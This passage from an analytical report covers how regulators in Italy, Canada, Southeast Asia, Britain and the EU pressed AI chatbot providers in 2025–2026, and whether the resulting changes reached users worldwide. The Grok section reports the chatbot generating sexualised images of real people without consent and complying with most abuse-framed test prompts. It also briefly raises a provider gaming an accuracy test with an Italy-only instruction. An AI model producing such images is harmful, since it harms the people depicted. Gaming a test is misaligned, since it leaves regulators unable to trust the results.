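Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, instead acted under consumer law, which it also enforces. In spring 2025 it opened cases against three chatbot providers for not clearly warning users that AI models make things up: DeepSeek, the French company Mistral, and the Turkish company Scaleup, whose Nova AI app gives access to other companies' models. The AGCM reasoned that choosing a chatbot is a commercial decision even when the chatbot is free, so leaving out an important warning can be an unfair commercial practice.

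All three companies offered binding commitments. The AGCM accepted DeepSeek's in December 2025 and published them in January 2026. It accepted the other two companies' in February and April 2026, and announced all three outcomes in *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026). It neither fined the companies nor found that they had broken the law. If a company breaks its commitments, the AGCM can reopen the case and fine it up to 10 million euros, and repeated failures can lead to a suspension of business for up to 30 days.

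| Commitment | Company | Could it reach other countries? |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent warning in Italian by the chat box | All three | Hardly, because of the language |
| Terms of service in Italian | DeepSeek, Mistral | Hardly |
| Website and help centre in Italian | Mistral | Only for Italian speakers |
| Clearer description of the service and its prices | Nova AI | Yes, if the company uses one home page and one set of price screens |
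| Looking up current information from reliable sources | DeepSeek | Yes, though the company could limit it to Italy |
| Better filtering of training data, and further training against false answers | DeepSeek | Yes, through the shared weights |

DeepSeek had shown Italians only a short notice, not in Italian, that answers were "for reference only", according to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers. DeepSeek agreed to add a second warning inside any answer about law, medicine or money. It also agreed to select the Italian terms of service by IP address, and Nova AI selects the warning in its app the same way. Mistral had one day to put its warning on the web version and a week for the app, which suggests that such a notice takes little work to add.

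The investigations may have had a small effect abroad before they ended. On 1 October 2025, DeepSeek and Nova AI added warnings to their chat windows. The warnings were in English, not Italian, so the companies may well have shown them to all users. If so, the final commitments narrowed the change by replacing a general notice with one written for Italy.

DeepSeek's promise to reduce false answers is the only commitment in these cases to improve a model as a whole. Before training, DeepSeek is to filter out poor data. After the main training, it is to train the model further with specialised question-and-answer pairs and with reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers. When the model is in use, it is to consult current information and prefer authoritative sources. The filtering and extra training change the weights, so DeepSeek would have to build a separate Italian model to keep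 the benefit in Italy. It has no reason to do so, because customers everywhere want fewer mistakes. DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its main models, so the improvement would reach people who run later versions on their own machines.

The commitment therefore meets the theory's conditions for worldwide change almost perfectly, but it may not have changed much. DeepSeek told the AGCM that it was already improving its training data and using retrieval, which means looking things up before answering. Every AI developer tries to reduce false answers for commercial reasons. The AGCM called the commitment an experiment in self-correction for AI models, but DeepSeek only has to report that it has taken the measures. PPC Land points out that the company doesn't have to show that the model makes fewer errors.

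The AGCM could have asked for more at modest cost. It could have drawn up a few thousand questions on Italian law, medicine and finance, kept them secret, and had experts mark DeepSeek's answers to one sample before the commitments took effect and to another afterwards. Each sample would need about 900 questions to reliably detect a fall in the error rate from 20% to 15%. DeepSeek could then have committed to reach a certain score and chosen how to do it. But such a target would also have tempted the company to add a system instruction only for Italian users, so the AGCM would have needed to send some of the questions from abroad.

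Mistral made no comparable commitment. It agreed to change notices, translations and links, but not the model. Nova AI couldn't have promised a better model, since its answers come from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. It promised to make clear that it only passes users' questions on to them. The Next Web's *Italy's antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* reports that these three cases are the first in which a European regulator obtained binding commitments on warnings about false answers, and predicts that other regulators will follow. If they do, providers may find it simpler to show a standard warning in every language.

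Using consumer law also let the AGCM avoid the problem that undid the Garante's fine, because it could deal directly with Paris-based Mistral without handing the case to a French authority. Italy's communications regulator disagreed in all three cases, arguing that chatbots work like search engines and fall under the EU's Digital Services Act. The AGCM replied that the Act leaves consumer law intact. The communications regulator reserved the right to open its own cases, so the dispute may continue.

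### The limits of famous cases

These cases can't be used to calculate how often small countries succeed. They became famous because something visible happened, such as a popular service becoming unavailable or an app disappearing from the stores. A provider makes no news if it quietly changes a setting after a regulator's letter, or if it ignores the letter, so the famous cases could make small countries look either stronger or weaker than they are. Regulators also choose their targets and may avoid companies they expect to refuse, which probably makes small countries look stronger.

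The timing was also unusual. In early 2023, OpenAI had fewer than 400 employees and no office in the EU, and its privacy paperwork was still in draft. Some of the changes it made for Italy were ones that any company of its size would soon have needed in Europe. A regulator that acts against an established provider today will find most of the easy improvements already in place and will have to ask for more demanding changes.

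Companies seldom explain why they changed a product, and Murati's denial is about as explicit as such statements get. Dated internal documents would be better evidence, and regulators can demand them. On the question of legal basis, the Garante obtained OpenAI's assessment of privacy risks, whose first draft was dated 24 February 2023, and a separate, undated assessment of legitimate interest, which it refused to accept as proof of earlier work. Requesting the design plans for the chat-history switch might have settled whether OpenAI began work on it before the ban. The Garante had no need to request them, because its task was to establish whether OpenAI had broken the law in Italy, not why users in other countries got a new setting.

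## Canada's privacy investigation of OpenAI and its demands after a mass shooting

Canada's federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation of ChatGPT on 4 April 2023, according to the Ontario Bar Association, four days after Italy announced its ban. By the time the findings came out in May 2026, OpenAI had retired both models they covered. The investigation probably contributed to a change in how OpenAI trains its models, which affects users everywhere. In February 2026, after a mass shooting, Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa and received a letter of commitments three days later. OpenAI said it had made the most important change in the letter months earlier.

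Canada is a bigger market than most. *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, 2026), a report by four authorities, gives OpenAI's own figures for Canada in January 2024 as several million monthly users and several hundred thousand paying subscribers. Even 500,000 subscribers paying US$20 a month would bring in US$120 million a year, perhaps 3% of OpenAI's 2024 revenue. OpenAI could have left Canada without serious loss, though it had reasons to stay.

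### What the privacy authorities found

The investigation began with one person's complaint that OpenAI had used their personal information without consent. In May 2023, the federal commissioner replaced that investigation with a joint one, run with the authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, which have their own privacy laws. The four regulators examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. They interviewed OpenAI employees in San Francisco and tested the chatbot in a laboratory between November 2023 and May 2024.

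OpenAI argued that Canadian law could not apply to anything it did before ChatGPT's launch, because it had no office or staff in Canada. The authorities replied that the company had built the models partly from Canadians' data and then offered the product to Canadians.

The investigators accepted that developing a chatbot was a legitimate purpose, but found that OpenAI had collected far more personal information than it needed, without valid consent. More than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from the open web, including social media and forums where people discuss their health and politics. OpenAI had not explained this clearly to the public, measured how accurate ChatGPT was about real people, or given them adequate ways to see, correct and delete information about themselves. It had also launched the models without a finished policy on how long to keep the data.

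OpenAI disagreed with the findings and said it complied with the laws in most respects. It negotiated all the same.

### Why the four authorities disagreed

According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*, the authorities reached different conclusions because they enforce different laws. The federal commissioner considered the case "conditionally resolved", meaning that OpenAI's changes will settle it if the company keeps its promises. British Columbia and Alberta considered it unresolved because OpenAI had not obtained, and could not obtain, consent for the data it took from the web. Quebec was satisfied on some points but not on consent or data retention. It also recommended that OpenAI stop training on users' chats unless they opt in.

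The federal commissioner can only make recommendations. The three provincial authorities can issue binding orders, but here they too only made recommendations.

The privacy authorities of British Columbia and Alberta reached the harshest conclusion, but it had little effect on ChatGPT. Taken literally, it means OpenAI can't lawfully offer people in either province any model trained on scraped personal information. If the authorities had ordered OpenAI to comply, it would have had to either rebuild its models without much of the web or leave two provinces with about ten million people. It would almost certainly have left. Both authorities let ChatGPT continue and joined the others in monitoring whether OpenAI kept its promises.

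The federal commissioner accepted that, with the new safeguards, OpenAI could rely on people's "implied consent" to training. In *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, the law professor Teresa Scassa (2026) calls this closer to fantasy than fiction. But she blames an outdated law more than the commissioner, and sees real value in a negotiated settlement that probably avoids litigation.

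### Which changes go beyond Canada

OpenAI said some measures were already in place and promised others by fixed dates. Much of the table's third column is inferred from how the product works, because the authorities rarely stated where a measure applied.

| Measure | Date | Reach | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking names, phone numbers and other identifying details in training data | In place by May 2026 | Worldwide, through the shared weights | Model |
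| Retiring GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from ChatGPT | July 2024 and April 2025 | Worldwide | Model |
| Web search with links to sources | In place by May 2026 | No country limit stated | Service |
| Blocking single details about a public figure | In place by May 2026 | No country limit stated | Filter |
| Blog post in English and French about privacy | May 2026 | Canada | Notice |
| Telling signed-out users that OpenAI may review their chats and train on them | By August 2026 | No country limit stated, but easy to limit | Notice |
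| Clearer copies of users' own data | By November 2026 | No country limit stated | Account tools |
| Testing a refusal to name public figures' young relatives or give their birth dates | By November 2026 | Worldwide if OpenAI trains it into the model | Model or filter |
| Progress reports every three months | Until OpenAI has met every commitment | Canadian authorities | None |

Masking is the most significant change. The authorities had recommended removing more personal information from the training data, and a separate model for Canada would have been extremely expensive. They also recommended that OpenAI stop collecting from sources rich in personal information, such as social media and forums, and train future models only on personal information for which it had valid consent, but OpenAI promised neither. A masked forum post is still useful for training, whereas a model trained without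 forums might be worse for everyone. OpenAI therefore chose the measure less likely to make its models worse outside Canada.

The authorities also wanted ChatGPT to display a permanent warning giving the measured accuracy of its statements about people. OpenAI responded by pointing to its web search and to the test results it publishes with new models.

It is uncertain how much credit Canada deserves for the masking tool. OpenAI told the authorities about the tool after seeing their preliminary findings and said it had introduced the tool during the investigation, but the authorities gave no date. European regulators were asking about the same training data. Dufresne (2026) said in *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* that OpenAI took steps to improve privacy "following our investigation", which makes the sequence sound simpler than it was. The signed-out notice and the blog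 post are easier to attribute to Canada because OpenAI agreed to them in the final negotiations.

### An investigation that outlived its models

GPT-3.5 powered ChatGPT for about 20 months and GPT-4 for about 25, based on the retirement dates in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The investigation took 37 months. The authorities finished testing two months before OpenAI retired GPT-3.5, then took another two years to publish their findings.

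OpenAI had already retired both models under investigation, so an order to retrain or erase them would not have affected ChatGPT's users. It had applied its new safeguards only to later models, so people who used the two retired models never benefited from them. The federal commissioner counted the retirements in OpenAI's favour because they ended the use of models trained on too much personal information. But AI companies routinely retire old models when they have better ones, and nothing in the findings suggests that OpenAI retired these because of Canada.

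A long investigation can still affect later models if it concerns a practice that carries over from one model to the next, such as how a company collects data. The delay may also make compliance cheaper, because a company about to train a new model can mask the data first and avoid paying for an extra training run.

The new model then needs checking, but the Canadian authorities did not test any model after GPT-4. They judged the masking tool largely from OpenAI's explanations. They could have reused their test questions on each new release and added questions about private individuals whose details appear online. This would probably have taken weeks, and it would have given some independent evidence of whether the tool worked.

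### The summons after Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her conversations about gun violence. According to Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, some employees wanted to alert the police. OpenAI banned the account but told nobody outside the company because it saw no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for doing so. It discovered her second account only after the police had named her.

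Evan Solomon, the federal minister for AI, summoned OpenAI's safety team on 23 February (Osman, 2026, *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). He and three other ministers met the company the next day and said they were disappointed. The justice minister threatened to legislate unless OpenAI changed its approach quickly, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*.

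OpenAI replied on 26 February in a letter from its vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary. Solomon objected that it contained no detailed plan (Global News, *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI’s changes after Tumbler Ridge*). On 4 March he spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then announced that Altman had agreed to several more requests. When the local news site Tumbler RidgeLines asked OpenAI about these requests, a spokesperson didn't confirm any particular one and said only that the company "remains committed to continuing this work" with the government (Ernst, *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*).

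| Commitment | Who stated it | Likely reach |
|---|---|---|
| Broader criteria for telling the police about a user, already in use | OpenAI | Probably worldwide |
| Working with Canada to strengthen the criteria further | OpenAI | Unclear |
| Direct contacts with Canadian police | OpenAI | Canada |
| Directing users in distress to local helplines | OpenAI | Wherever OpenAI knows the user's location |
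| Better detection of banned users who return | OpenAI | Probably worldwide |
| Periodic review of the thresholds for automatic flagging | OpenAI | Probably worldwide |
| Reviewing previously flagged cases under the new criteria | Solomon only | Cases for Canadian police |
| Assessing how to include Canadian experts in reviews of high-risk cases | Solomon only | Canada |
| A full report on new systems for identifying high-risk users and repeat offenders | Solomon only | Canadian government |

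### Whether the new police criteria apply everywhere

In the letter, O'Leary (2026) wrote that OpenAI could now refer a user if there might be a risk of imminent violence, even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under these criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. Experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases.

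The criteria probably apply worldwide. O'Leary described one protocol and mentioned no limit by country, and OpenAI would find it hard to defend a higher threshold elsewhere after admitting that the old one had missed a mass murderer. Privacy laws and the quality of police contacts may still affect what OpenAI does in a particular country, and the promise to develop the criteria further for "the Canadian context" could lead to a separate Canadian version.

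Canada probably did not cause the original change. O'Leary dated it to "several months ago", which puts it before the summons and almost certainly before the shooting, which had happened only 16 days earlier. OpenAI did not answer when reporters asked for the exact date, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*.

If the date is right, OpenAI loosened its criteria while the attacker was still alive but did not apply the new criteria to the account it had already banned. That makes the review of old cases the most valuable of Solomon's requests. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that he wanted OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the previous year. Unfortunately, this review is also one of the promises for which Solomon's word is the only evidence.

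### What Canada has checked and enacted since

Solomon told reporters that by 10 April the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal research body, had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report (rdnewsNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026)). The institute could learn OpenAI's rules from the protocols, but it would need a sample of flagged conversations and the decisions on them to learn whether reviewers follow those rules.

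Outsiders can't easily test whether the new criteria for referring accounts to police apply worldwide, because they would have to type convincing threats and might send police to someone's home. OpenAI could instead publish how many accounts it flags, reviews and refers each month in each country. If referrals jumped at the same time in Canada, France and Brazil, that would be good evidence that the criteria apply worldwide.

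Legal change has been slower. In late May, Giansante wrote that no clear legal framework required AI companies to alert the authorities to dangerous behaviour. On 21 September, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, arguing that one phone call to the national police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). B.C. Attorney General Niki Sharma said OpenAI had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). She was still calling for national safeguards and had asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*).

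Suing in California makes sense for a province with little power over the company at home, because the province would not need to enforce a Canadian judgment in the United States.

### Fast promises and slow findings

The ministers had OpenAI's written promises 16 days after the shooting, but could not legally enforce them. OpenAI risked a new law if it refused, though that threat weakens as public attention moves on. It also had a reason to seek goodwill, because it was discussing a possible Canadian office with British Columbia that same month. American states were also pressing chatbot providers over safety, so OpenAI had others to satisfy besides the ministers in Ottawa.

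The federal privacy commissioner couldn't issue orders either, but the investigation was based on existing laws and produced formal findings and commitments with deadlines. OpenAI must send evidence of its progress every three months until it has met all the commitments. Solomon's list had no published deadlines, and in late May Giansante wrote that OpenAI had yet to provide its plan.

Masking changes the model itself, whereas the ministers mostly asked for changes to the service around it, to account rules and the work of human reviewers. The new criteria for referring users to police therefore apply worldwide only because of OpenAI's own policy, and the company could narrow them again without anyone outside noticing.

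A mass shooting brought the ministers more attention than any privacy authority can count on, and they asked mainly for things OpenAI was already doing or could do quickly. Their example therefore doesn't show that regulators should simply copy them.

### The privacy objection to telling the police more

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, preferred to make companies disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them. He argued that the answer cannot simply be to make companies monitor private conversations and report them to the police.

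Part of the worry is that almost any screening system will flag far more innocent people than attackers. Suppose that 500 million people use a chatbot and 500 of them are planning an attack. If the company reports 90% of the planners but also wrongly reports one in 10,000 other users, the police will hear about 450 planners and 50,000 innocent people. These numbers are invented, but any search for something very rare has this problem. Some of the 50,000 would be novelists, and others would be people in distress who might stop confiding in anyone if a chatbot conversation brought police to their home.

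Giansante replies that banks must already report suspicious transactions, and health professionals must report patients who seriously threaten others. Without a similar duty, AI companies set their own reporting thresholds and face no consequences when they get them wrong. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, likewise wanted one national threshold for all AI companies. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026), the media scholars Taylor Owen and Helen Hayes proposed bringing chatbots under a revised online harms law.

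The privacy objection is weaker than usual in the Tumbler Ridge case. OpenAI's staff had already read the conversations and considered them serious enough for a ban, so calling the police would not have required any new monitoring. Disclosing the old threshold would have let the public criticise it, but disclosure alone would not have obliged anyone to call the police.

A legal duty to report could easily go too far, though. If a company can be penalized for failing to report but not for a false report, it will report whenever it is in doubt, as banks tend to do. Limiting the duty to cases that a trained person has reviewed, and publishing how many reports proved useful, would reduce that risk. The duty would still miss some dangerous people. Anyone has been able to use ChatGPT without an account since April 2024, and OpenAI can tell the police much less about who those users are.

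## The restrictions on Grok's image tools in 2026

In January 2026, after an international outcry over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, the social network X announced a worldwide change and a geofenced one in the same post. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok a few days earlier. It is unclear whether pressure from these small markets caused the worldwide change, because British and EU regulators were pressing X in the same week, and X could have satisfied any of these governments with a local restriction.

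Elon Musk owns X, and his company xAI develops Grok. X restricted some ways of using Grok much more than others. On X, people can mention the Grok account in a post and get a public reply, chat with Grok in a tab, or press an "Edit image" button on a picture. They can also use the separate Grok app and website.

### The first two weeks of January

In late December 2025, X users were asking Grok to undress people in photos or put them in bikinis, and the Grok account posted the results publicly. The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics analysed about 20,000 images the account produced between 25 December and 1 January. Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that more than half showed people in "minimal attire". Most of these people were women, and 2% appeared to be minors. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*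 cites an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

India's IT ministry acted early, ordering X on 2 January to review Grok's technical safeguards and governance, according to LexisNexis' *IT Ministry orders X to ‘audit’ and cease morphed pictures of women* (2026). X first insisted that it already complied with Indian law. By 11 January, it had accepted its mistake and blocked about 3,500 pieces of content, according to government sources cited in LexisNexis' *X ‘accepts its mistake’, assures it will comply with Indian laws* (2026).

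Ofcom, the British regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users in Britain (Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*). On 8 January, the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok (Fortune, 2026).

On 9 January, the day of Ofcom's deadline, the Grok account began telling X users that they needed a paid subscription to create or edit images. The standalone app stayed free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Within X, the limit applied only to free users' requests in public replies, and the "Edit image" button still worked for them, according to TechSpot (2026). The Verge (2026) used free accounts to test the website, the app and the tab in X, and Grok readily complied, in one case with a full "nudify".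 Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, called the paywall "monetizing abuse".

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reports that Indonesian officials said Grok lacked effective safeguards against pornographic images based on photos of Indonesian residents. It also reports that the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission had already sent notices to X and xAI that month demanding stronger safeguards, and that the commission said the block would stay until those safeguards were in place.

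On Monday, 12 January, Ofcom opened a formal investigation. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can also ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from a platform, or internet providers to block it. In Parliament, Kendall raised the prospect of a fine and a block, and said the government would make it a crime for companies to supply tools for creating nude images of people without their consent. Musk had called the British government "fascist" over the weekend.

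On Tuesday, *The Telegraph* reported that the Grok account had started to censor its responses to requests such as "put her in a bikini". X had not yet announced anything.

On 14 January, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into whether xAI had violated state law. Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, told Parliament he had heard that morning that X was acting to comply fully with British law. X published its statement that night.

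### One statement with two rules

*X claims it has stopped Grok from undressing people* (Peters, 2026) reprinted the whole post. X wrote that technical measures now prevented the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis, and that this applied to "all users, including paid subscribers". X also repeated that only subscribers could create or edit images through the account.

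X wrote under a separate heading, "Geoblock update", that it now stopped all users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". The block covered the Grok account and the Grok chat inside X.

Under these restrictions, the Grok account should have refused to edit a photo of a user's colleague to show them in a bikini, whatever country the user was in. Requests for a new picture of a real person in a bikini should have been refused only where the law prohibited such images.

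X's editing rule is most naturally read as worldwide, because X limited the geoblock to certain jurisdictions but put no such limit on the editing rule. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an overview of the case, also reads it this way. However, X didn't use the word "worldwide", and "all users, including paid subscribers" could refer only to the kinds of account. The two rules were easy to confuse. The Associated Press opened its report by saying that Grok would no longer edit photos in this way in places where that is illegal, which merges the two rules and makes the whole change sound local.

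X didn't list the places where it considered the images illegal, but according to TechSpot they included the United Kingdom, where a law against creating intimate deepfakes without consent was coming into force that week. Musk wrote on the same day that Grok's principle was to obey the law of each country or state. That principle fits the geoblock but doesn't explain the editing rule.

### What testers found

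AI Forensics repeated its analysis of the Grok account and found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from around half to below 10% by 13–14 January (*AI-Generated Image Abuse*, 2026). This is the best evidence that the account's behaviour really changed, and that the change wasn't confined to one small country. But the paywall had shut out free users a few days earlier, so some of the fall may have come from a change in who was making requests. The overall percentage also can't show whether Grok refused the same requests in every country.

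The other routes to Grok's image tools remained much less restricted. On the day of the statement, reporters at The Verge used a free account in the Grok app to make revealing images of a person in a bikini. The next day, the Associated Press found that free users could still edit images with the button on X and on the standalone website and app. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the AP also generated images of people in bikinis from a free account in California.

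WIRED's *Elon Musk's Grok 'Undressing' Problem Isn't Fixed* reports that WIRED journalists used free accounts on Grok's website in Britain and the United States to remove the clothing from two images of men. In the British app, Grok asked for a year of birth and then made the image. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics told WIRED that the website could still produce photorealistic nudity that Grok on X could not. These few attempts prove that a gap exists, but they don't show how often a request would succeed.

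Reuters ran a larger test after X announced the new curbs. Nine reporters gave Grok prompts framed as real abuse, often telling it that the person in the photo had not consented. According to Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round, including 31 where the reporters had said that the subject was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Five days later, it did so for 29 of 43. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with samples this small, a difference this large would appear about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical prompts. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carried the Reuters story, reports that Grok's public account, however, was no longer producing as many images as before.

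| Route to Grok | What X announced on 14 January | What testers found |
|---|---|---|
| Public replies from the Grok account | No editing of real people into revealing clothing, for all users; generation geoblocked where illegal | Share of images in minimal attire fell from around half to below 10% |
| Grok chat inside X | Generation geoblocked where illegal | A reporter could still undress photos of himself |
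| "Edit image" button on X | Not mentioned by name | Still open to free users on 15 January |
| Standalone app and website | Nothing | Free users could still make revealing images, and nudity on the website |

The reporter in the second row worked for The Verge, and Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes his experiment. The app and the website also undressed him in images for free, and the website didn't require an account.

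These results suggest that X made the worldwide change at the service level, by putting a filter or an instruction on the Grok account, and left the underlying image model much as it was. If xAI had retrained the model to refuse, the app and the website should also have become stricter, provided they ran on the same model.

### How the Asian countries restored access

The Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January, two days after X's announcement, so its officials apparently didn't think the announcement was enough. They lifted the block on 21 January after several agencies completed a technical assessment, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026). According to Reuters' *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026), the country's cybercrime centre said Grok's developer, xAI, had promised that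 the platform would "no longer use any content manipulation". That goes further than the worldwide rule, which covered only revealing clothing and only the Grok account. But NTD's *Philippines to End Ban on X’s AI Chatbot Grok* (2026) reports that xAI made the promise specifically for the Philippines, so if the company kept it, Filipinos lost a tool that people elsewhere could still use.

Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, twelve days after restricting it. Two days earlier, officials had met X to obtain clarification and commitments on preventive measures and Malaysian law. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) quotes the regulator as saying that X had confirmed the required security measures were in place. The regulator had also appointed solicitors to begin legal proceedings but did not explain what these would involve, according to The Sun Malaysia's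 *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk's Grok chatbot*.

Indonesia waited until 1 February to lift its block on Grok, and attached conditions. In a letter to the communications minister, X listed stronger technical protection, limits on certain features, revised internal rules and a procedure for responding to incidents. Officials said they would keep testing these measures and could block Grok again (VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*). On paper, this was the most demanding of the three arrangements, because it didn't rely on X's assurance alone.

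All three governments described their terms as compliance with national law or as changes for the local market. Two days after Indonesia relented, Reuters reported that Grok still made sexualised images of people who had not consented. This suggests that a government would have been mistaken to accept the 14 January announcement as a general fix, though it doesn't prove that X broke its promises in Asia, where a geoblock may have worked.

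### What the investigations had produced by December

The larger jurisdictions moved more slowly. Ofcom's investigation was still open on 14 October, when the regulator updated its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding that X broke the law, but it had found that some accounts could reach pornography on X without an age check. X fixed this immediately. The fix was the clearest product change from the British investigation, but the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. After the fix, Ofcom stopped pursuing the duties that concern children's access to harmful content and concentrated on illegal content, which includes intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material.

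The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). An official said X's measures had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*.

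More than ten months later, the investigation had no outcome. The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) that the Commission already has a strong case. The Act requires X to identify and reduce the risks its service creates, but none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as low risk. Vergnolle also notes that American officials are pressing Europe to enforce the Act less strictly.

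A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December. It gives the EU a more specific rule, but X could comply by blocking the tools only in the EU.

Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is supporting the Commission's investigation because X has its European base in Ireland. Irish regulators have also acted on two matters that don't concern the edited photos. In September Coimisiún na Meán opened an investigation into whether X keeps children away from pornography and violence (The Irish Times' *X faces Irish investigation over concerns children not protected from pornography* (2026)). In November X suspended the training of AI models on information about other people that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered, which Ireland's data-protection authority had requested, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator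 Request* (2026).

In California, Bonta urged xAI to prevent further harassment of women and girls with Grok's editing tools, while his office examined whether the company had broken state law. Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in January over deepfakes of herself. Sexualised deepfakes of famous women, including St. Clair, were still on Grok months after X's pledge, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

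### Why part of the change was worldwide

X announced a geoblock and a worldwide restriction together, so it clearly could limit a restriction to particular countries. The usual economic explanation, that a company changes its product everywhere because two versions would cost too much, therefore doesn't work well here. X must have had another reason to stop the edits in places where nobody could force it to.

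The Asian blocks may be one reason for the restrictions. The Grok account was visibly refusing requests by 13 January, three days after Indonesia's block and two days after Malaysia's. A rapid series of national blocks could have alarmed xAI even if each market was worth little, because nobody knew how many countries would follow. The British press at the time described both the Asian blocks and the Ofcom investigation as pressure on X.

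But the blocks can't have caused the paywall, which came first. X could also have responded to them with a local restriction, which is how it later satisfied the Philippines. And if X had made the worldwide change to regain access to Indonesia and Malaysia, it would probably have settled with them at about the same time. Instead, Malaysians waited nine days after the announcement for access, and Indonesians waited more than two weeks. The delay is only weak evidence, since the two governments may have been slow to check what X had done.

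The timing fits British pressure at least as well as pressure from Indonesia and Malaysia. X introduced the paywall on the day of Ofcom's deadline, and the stricter refusals became visible the day after the formal investigation began. Ofcom could threaten a share of X's worldwide revenue, while Indonesia and Malaysia had cut off access only to their own markets. According to an account of the EU investigation, X changed course under pressure from European regulators.

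British law explains the geoblock better than it explains the editing rule. X needed to stop the images only in Britain to satisfy a British prohibition. Starmer's remark that X was moving towards compliance with British law also fits a local measure. The remark isn't firm evidence of a deal, because his spokesperson was relying on media reports when welcoming what X had done.

California's investigation can't have caused the refusals that *The Telegraph* noticed, because Bonta announced it a day later. X may have known it was coming, though, and it may have affected the wording or timing of the statement. There was otherwise little official pressure in the United States. On 19 January, Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) described government intervention there as limited.

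Pressure through the app stores would better explain a worldwide rule, because X and Grok could lose users in many countries at once if Apple and Google removed them. A campaign called "Get Grok Gone" wrote to both companies, and American senators made similar demands. Quartz reported that neither company had publicly responded by the time of X's announcement. They may have complained to X privately. But if xAI was mainly worried about the stores, it should have fixed the Grok app first, and the app was one of the places where xAI made the fewest changes.

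Concern about reputation fits the pattern of restrictions better. The Grok account posted its pictures in public, where victims saw them and researchers could count them. X applied its strictest rule to that account and barely restricted the app and website, where people make images in private. A company might do this to end the visible scandal while keeping the feature for its customers. But xAI didn't behave like a company worried about its reputation. It answered press inquiries with an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies", and Musk posted a picture of Starmer in a bikini.

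A filter for British users alone also couldn't have stopped someone in Texas from asking the Grok account to undress a British woman in a public reply. X could have hidden such pictures from British readers, but it would have had to recognise every one. This may have made a worldwide rule the easiest way to satisfy several governments, though none had the power to impose one. It doesn't explain why X restricted newly generated pictures of real people only by location, since the Grok account could post those too.

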